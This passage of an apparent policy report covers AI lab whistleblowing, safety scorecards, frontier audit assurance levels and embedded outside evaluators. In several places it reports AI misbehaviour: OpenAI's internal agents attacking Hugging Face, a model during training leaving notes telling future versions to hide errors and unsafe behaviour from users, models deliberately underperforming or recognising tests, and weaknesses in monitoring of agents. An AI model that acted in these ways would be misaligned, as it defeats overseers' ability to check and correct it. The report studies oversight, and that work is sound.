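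Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, quickly agreed with Coxon's claim about what insiders believe. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is a longer period than Coxon's "end of the decade", and one person's estimate isn't a survey of the industry. But Hubinger also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This admission is probably more informative than the resignation, because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, knew the state of the research, and was saying something unflattering about his own team's progress.

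On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet". He called for a slowdown in developing the most advanced models, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. His statement about control is too broad to test without a definition of control, since companies keep most of their systems within limits most of the time.

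### Would the law have protected them?

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but do little for an employee who thinks a legal product is dangerous. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, goes further, but it protects only certain employees, and only when they report to certain recipients.

The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's requirements or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

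Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter.

Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees, since they were investigating a serious incident. Wang's position is less clear, because it depends on what she did as a program manager. The law would treat their various activities quite differently:

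| Activity | Would SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring | Probably, if he had reasonable cause to see a specific and substantial danger |
| Balesni's talks with a board member and an executive | The listeners probably qualify; a proposal about future designs may not describe a specific enough danger |
| Messages to METR or Greenblatt | No, because outside evaluators are not on the list |
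| Posts on X and Wang's work on the pacing petition | No, because the public is not on the list |

If the researchers sued, the outcome would depend largely on why OpenAI had fired them. If they showed that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. That would force it to produce the evidence it has kept private. But if OpenAI fired them for contact with evaluators, SB 53 would not protect them, even though OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR.

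SB 53 would have helped Coxon even less. A researcher who trains models may well not be a covered employee, and Coxon's complaint was about the whole AI race rather than a specific danger at Anthropic.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would cover more people, including former employees and independent contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company had not otherwise broken the law. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. In New York City, Julie Menin, the council speaker, has proposed giving whistleblowers part of the penalties that their reports lead to.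 The money could make up for lost company shares. It could also tempt people to make weak accusations, though they would be paid only if the city recovered a penalty.

The companies have internal channels too. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors in March 2024 and later published its policy on raising concerns. Under its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised not to use non-disparagement clauses that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. An anonymous channel helps people who want to report a problem without being identified, but it would have been of little use to Korbak and Balesni, who had already argued openly with their colleagues and bosses.

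OpenAI's employees needed a written rule on what they could tell evaluators and how. The company could set one by naming the approved organisations and messaging systems and the few off-limits subjects, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

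## Public scorecards and independent audits

Most people who want to judge an AI company have only published documents to go on. Two projects compare those documents systematically. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades developers on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose. Neither group can look inside the companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits by people with that access.

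### How the Safety Index works

The July 2026 edition of the Safety Index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also send every company 35 questions about matters that are rarely public, such as whistleblowing rules and payments to outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

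Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert gives letter grades in the domains they know, using a fixed standard rather than a curve, and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. It averages the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

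Because the domains count equally, an indicator counts for more when its domain has fewer indicators. If the experts weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each of the four on existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people) would make up about 4% of the overall grade, and each of the ten on information sharing less than 2%.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
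|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Overall, winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

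Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so a few slightly higher grades would have prevented its drop. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much too large to be explained by such small differences in grading.

The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

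The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI led the risk assessment domain in that edition, thanks to its broad range of tests and work with outside testers. But the institute had also noted as a weakness that, by OpenAI's own account, outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use", which left the risks of using a model inside the company largely unexamined.

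### How the Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products can build on. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover the data, labour and compute that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure, and all points count equally.

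For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM researchers asked companies to report on themselves. Seven did, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with some help from an AI agent.

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest in the project's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic lost 5.

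These falls overstate how much more secretive the companies became, because the researchers had changed the indicators and made several stricter. Effort also affects the scores, since companies that write their own reports tend to do considerably better. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write one, compared with 74% a year earlier. Anthropic was an exception, because it didn't write a report but still earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, as well as some that OpenAI didn't.

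### Do the scorecards reward disclosure instead of safety?

The Transparency Index is designed to give companies points for disclosing their practices, regardless of how good those practices are. One indicator covers how a developer divides its compute among its teams. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records OpenAI's answer as "Not disclosed" and gives it no point. A company that disclosed giving its safety team 1% of its compute could have earned the same point as one that gave 20%. Another indicator covers the pay and protection of the people who produce training data, and a company can earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't know.

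IBM's score of 95 therefore means that outsiders have more information to examine, not that its models are safe. According to Stanford University (2025), IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it, and the only one to let outside organisations such as auditors see the data.

The objection partly applies to the Safety Index. One indicator gives credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's own questionnaire, and companies with no safety framework got slightly better grades for having signed general commitments. The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies say and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and it leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

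A rough test is to recalculate the averages without the information-sharing domain. The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, so this calculation uses the lowest score each letter allows. Anthropic's average falls from 2.55 to 2.40, OpenAI's from 2.10 to 1.98, Google DeepMind's from 1.95 to 1.80, and Meta's from 1.05 to 1.00. The order stays the same, so the ranking doesn't depend on that domain. But this doesn't fully resolve the objection, because the experts also rely on company documents in most of the other domains.

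The experts lower grades for bad conduct when they learn of it. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism. They gave xAI a failing grade on current harms because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. But they can't mark a company down for conduct that stays secret, so a company that hides its failures well will look better than one whose failures leak.

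Silence is also more informative in a questionnaire than in a system card. A company may leave a topic out of a system card for lack of space, but xAI received direct questions about its whistleblowing rules and could easily have answered them if the answers were good. Another possible reason for not answering is that xAI doesn't care what the institute thinks.

Neither ranking is a reliable guide for a customer choosing a chatbot. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The rankings may be more useful for putting pressure on companies, though probably not for pushing them to earn top scores. Wan and colleagues note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of their index, and suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but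 gain little from an excellent one.

### What an audit would add

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as independent outsiders rigorously checking developers' safety and security claims and evaluating the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information for both tasks. Neither scorecard is an audit by this definition, nor is a test of a public chatbot.

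They give several reasons, besides the legitimate secrecy discussed earlier, why publishing more would not be enough. Much of the evidence takes an expert to interpret. Products increasingly combine several models, which makes it harder to tell from the final answer how the system produced it. Future models may deliberately do badly on tests, which would be hard to detect from their answers alone. And in other industries, companies that check their own work have a poor record.

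The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud or help with weapons.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes important files or resists human control.
- **Information security**, including theft of model weights and customers' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

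The last category would include the disputes over ChatGPT for Teens, which an audit limited to weapons and hacking would miss. To test the list, Brundage and colleagues compared it with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The four categories covered every case except those that did little harm or did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars. The researchers deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

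They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the developer. They describe four forms of this "abstraction error". An auditor may examine the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one, or approve a product whose filters the company later changes. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. The servers that store the weights may be insecure even if the public service is secure.

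The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the first of these. The main model involved was internal, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would not have covered it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what it is doing, and how the company makes decisions.

### The four assurance levels

AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are a proposed way to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor who spends three years at a company can be more confident than one who spends three weeks. A high level means that the auditor is confident in the audit's conclusion, which could be that the company's safeguards are terrible.

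At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, a small team examines one system for a few weeks or months. It can query several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the safety filters. The company also provides an organisation chart, some internal information and formal written statements, which the team takes largely at face value. The team might conclude that it found no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It could say little about the company's other models, and its conclusion would soon be out of date.

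An **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors get partial access to the inner workings of important models, along with records of compute and decisions, and interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They could confirm that the company followed its release rules for a particular launch and would probably notice carelessness or cherry-picked results, but they could miss a hidden training run.

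**AAL-3, high assurance.** Auditors stay for several years and may examine any model, process or decision. They see the training data and relevant internal messages, and software continuously monitors training and deployment. Their conclusions assume that this monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They could report that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. They would catch most concealment, but might miss it if the company had tampered with the monitoring.

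**AAL-4 (very high assurance)** requires several independent teams to make unannounced inspections, use logs that reveal tampering, and check the chips for modifications, even destroying a few to do so. Employees can earn rewards for reporting compute that the company has not accounted for. The auditors still trust well-studied cryptography and assume that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat. AAL-4 is the only level that can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the standard from arms control and think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

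They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. As one of the first examples, they cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Several co-authors work at METR, so they are partly judging their own colleagues' work. They also concede that some other industries would not call such a limited examination an audit.

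Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to become practical by mid-2026. Evaluators have since begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought that with large investments soon, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, though they were unsure of both dates.

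Their cost estimates are also very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford any of these. The bigger obstacles are probably the shortage of qualified auditors and the company's reluctance to give them access.

### Auditing "a fifth of our compute goes to safety"

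Suppose a company claims that a fifth of last year's compute went to safety research, and its records show 200 of 1,000 units of compute going to safety. The numbers in this example are invented, as are the auditors' findings.

| Level | New evidence | Result | What the auditor could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A signed statement from the company | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | "The company states that the share was 20%. We did not verify this." |
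| AAL-2 | Compute records, and a sample of 100 equal-sized "safety" jobs, 30 of which were really product work | 140 / 1,000 = 14% | "The records we saw support a share of about 14%." |
| AAL-3 | Monitoring of all the company's computing, which reveals another 400 units at a second data centre | 140 / 1,400 = 10% | "The share was about 10%, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring." |
| AAL-4 | Checks on the chips, which reveal that 35 of the 140 safety units did other work under false logs | 105 / 1,400 = 7.5% | "The share was about 7.5%, even allowing for attempts to deceive us." |

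The AAL-2 auditor would need to treat the 14% as an estimate, because a sample of 100 jobs might by chance contain more or less product work than the rest. The usual margin of error would put the true share between about 12% and 16%. That would rule out the company's 20%, provided the records are honest and complete. Brundage and colleagues warn that tracking compute is technically difficult, so auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust much of what companies report about their compute.

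AAL-2 might well have been enough to settle the dispute over how much compute OpenAI's Superalignment team received and how often managers refused its requests. An auditor could have learned both from the company's compute records, which nobody has accused it of forging, and a few interviews.

Even an AAL-4 auditor could not have determined what OpenAI's promise meant. An audit is useful only after the company has said what it is counting, as a share of what total, and over what period.

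### Who pays the auditor?

Companies that want an audit would normally choose the auditor and pay for it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say payment must not depend on the findings but admit this isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again. An unpaid evaluator has a similar problem if it needs the company's permission to test the next model.

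Financial auditors have faced this conflict for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from the company might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. That autumn Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over several years. It went bankrupt in December, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

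Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The example doesn't quite fit, because Enron provided well under 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen, which was more than $8 billion. The conflict was sharper in Houston, where Enron was the local office's largest client and the partners in charge of the audit had the most to lose. An AI auditor could likewise have many clients and still have one person whose career depends on a single developer. A limit on each client's share of revenue would not prevent this. Banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, would help more. So would changing the lead auditor every few years.

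A revenue limit would also be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few potential clients. In other fields, a client's fees start to threaten an auditor's independence at 10% or 15% of the auditor's revenue. A firm that audited only the nine companies in the Safety Index, for equal fees, would get about 11% of its revenue from each, already above the stricter limit. Most real firms would start with fewer clients.

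Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3. They also want research on other ways to pay for audits at the lower levels, with progress by the end of 2026, before the current arrangement becomes too established to change. Developers could all pay into a common fund that assigns an auditor to each, for example. The companies would still pay for the audits, but none could reward a friendly auditor with another contract.

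Companies that choose their own auditors can shop around for a lenient one without asking anyone to lie, for instance by hiring whichever firm agrees to the narrowest questions. Standard contract terms would make that harder by setting a minimum level of access and requiring auditors to disclose who paid them and what they were allowed to publish. Auditors should also be free to widen their questions during the audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors may.

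People who move between auditors and developers create another conflict of interest, since an auditor may go easy on a company she hopes will hire her. The proposal includes cooling-off periods in both directions and bars lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. But few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. As a compromise, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. The Transparency Index had a similar problem when Klyman joined Google in October 2025. His co-authors say the scores were final before he started, and one of them independently reviewed his contributions.

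Auditors also need oversight. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit body for AI, which would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. It could test an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reached the same conclusion. Governments would approve its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

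Such a body would need new laws to give it real power. Until those laws exist, Brundage and colleagues propose relying on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. That pressure will have little effect on a developer that sells nothing to businesses or governments, or that keeps its most capable models for its own use.

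## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as an employee. By mid-November, six people from METR were working at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. Such evaluators could do much of what Brundage and colleagues wanted from an AAL-2 audit, such as reading internal records and interviewing staff. How much they can do in practice depends on each company's terms, and OpenAI's are much narrower than Anthropic's.

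### What a test of the finished model misses

Outside testers have usually worked on a model shortly before its release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported such tests on early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and long tasks done without human help.

These tests help to show what customers could do with a model, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while only the company is using the model. The model might start running without permission on the company's own computers, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example, which came mainly from an internal model.

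Much of the risk also depends on the company's own practices, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to a warning. Questioning the model may not reveal either. Apollo also worries that models recognise tests. Records of ordinary work inside the company are less affected by this problem, because the model had less reason to suspect a test.

Training can also produce evidence that tests of the finished model miss. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tested only the released model might never learn about the notes, or whether OpenAI had removed the tendency or only taught the model not to write it down.

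Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it has a stake in the argument. But the events at OpenAI support it well.

### What METR could see before

For about a year before the pledges, Anthropic had let METR read private material so that METR could review the company's reports arguing that its models pose little risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. Anthropic's report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, which the company called very low but not negligible. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

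METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence mostly clear but called for more analysis in places. In May 2026, METR was much more critical of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development in any field. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR updated its review to cover the expected changes and published both versions with an account of how they differed (METR, 2026).

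METR's verdict doesn't mean the risk was high, because a weak argument can still have a correct conclusion. But METR had publicly contradicted a company whose permission it needed for further work, and five months later the company gave it far more access. A developer that only wanted flattering reviews would probably have looked for another reviewer.

The reviews were still seriously limited because METR was judging an argument that Anthropic had written, mostly from material that Anthropic had supplied. If the argument and the material both left out a problem, METR had little chance of finding it.

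At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face after it happened. METR read the agents' logs, which can show how that attack unfolded but not whether the company's other agents were misbehaving.

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood also tried working inside OpenAI, each sending one researcher from 21 July until 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

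The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. According to the summary, the researchers had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI says it has patched them, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. They had also agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary and could not disclose the redactions independently, so readers could not judge how much was missing. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

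### The pledges and the five conditions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September that called on the industry to slow down. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and offered evaluators "employee-like access". Six days after the essay, Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. This access would let them verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

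"Employee-like" is vague, however. A recruiter and the head of alignment research are both employees, but a recruiter's access would be of little use to an evaluator. On 18 September more than 100 people signed an open letter that is more exact. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

1. AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment depends on its findings. The evaluator has full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
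2. Each company takes in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak promptly and directly to the company's board. The company can redact material only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and has limited time to do it.
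4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, meaning the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. The exceptions are for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

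The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who grades companies for the AI Safety Index. Others work for evaluators such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which stood to gain from wider access. The letter mentions AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations that those three organisations had begun to use, but says embedded evaluation will need much more work.

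These are minimum conditions. They allow a company to choose its evaluators and to pay them, as long as the fee doesn't depend on what they find. Experts had raised concerns about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

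### METR at Anthropic

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One Reuters source said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that gave up most of that control.

The six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture (the design of the network).

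METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's summer work at OpenAI, because readers can at least learn when METR considers a redaction unreasonable.

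The exclusion of architecture could matter a good deal, because it covers whether a company has adopted the kind of design that worried Korbak and Balesni, in which a model writes down less of its reasoning. That is one of the most important things an evaluator could want to know. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks, since evaluators may also work for its rivals, but will generally try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. So METR may get an answer if it knows to ask and Anthropic agrees that the question is important enough.

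The worry about leaks is reasonable because METR disclosed two notable security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. To limit the risk, the six people at Anthropic work under binding agreements, and even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

Six people is also a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He predicted that METR's six would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Unlike Anthropic, a bank also can't negotiate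 its examiners' access or decline to have them back, a difference Krell didn't mention.

### SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

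SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the bottom tier. It has published a pilot review of the previous chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and is now reviewing the one in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Until then, a favourable review from SecureBio will be weaker evidence than one from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

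Accenture, the consulting company, is a stranger choice. Its AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it thinks that in the long run "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out how odd it is to announce an arrangement and say in the same text that it should work differently.

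Accenture's other business with Anthropic probably breaks the conditions in the open letter, which came out on the same day as the Accenture deal, though payment alone wouldn't. Accenture helps large organisations adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has partnered with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. It therefore has a commercial interest in those clients trusting Claude, and its own evaluators could damage that trust.

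Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for survival. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the pressure would fall on Faculty, much as it fell on Arthur Andersen's Houston office. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. That would ease the pressure somewhat.

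METR has much weaker financial ties. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers provide access and free use of their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's funders as individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still questions METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. The concern is fair in a field where many people know one another, but METR's review in May suggests that these connections haven't stopped it from criticising Anthropic.

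### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a specific task.

**Apollo** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, which means attempts by a model to weaken the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they are to assess:

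- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong tests don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. For the training part, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that the agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

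**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including problems the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did during training and set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited chains of thought. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will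 report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

**Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main purpose isn't to check OpenAI's claims for outsiders.

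| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Apollo: four claims about subversion. METR: one training run. Transluce: tests of alignment |
| Systems seen | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams; not customer data, legal advice or, usually, architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records for each task; no internal Slack |
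| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Apollo: employees approved by OpenAI. Transluce's published terms mention no interviews |
| Payment | None; METR uses its own funds | None to METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can say whether it thinks a cut was justified | Intellectual property and other confidential information, including evidence; evaluators can say how the cuts affected their conclusions |
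| Publication | No veto | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR can publicly challenge redactions | Transluce can go to its OpenAI contact, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic mostly restricts the subjects that METR can learn about, while OpenAI restricts evaluators to certain people, models and periods. This affects what each evaluator can discover by chance. An Anthropic engineer who is worried about something that nobody at METR has thought of can walk over and mention it. At OpenAI, an engineer could do this only if the conversation fell within an evaluator's scope.

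The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. Transluce could discover that OpenAI's tests had failed on a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack and be unable to tell the public. OpenAI's safety committee would at least find out, because it will receive the unredacted report. That is a strength of the arrangement, given the doubts about how much the committee hears.

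### From an employee's remark to a published sentence

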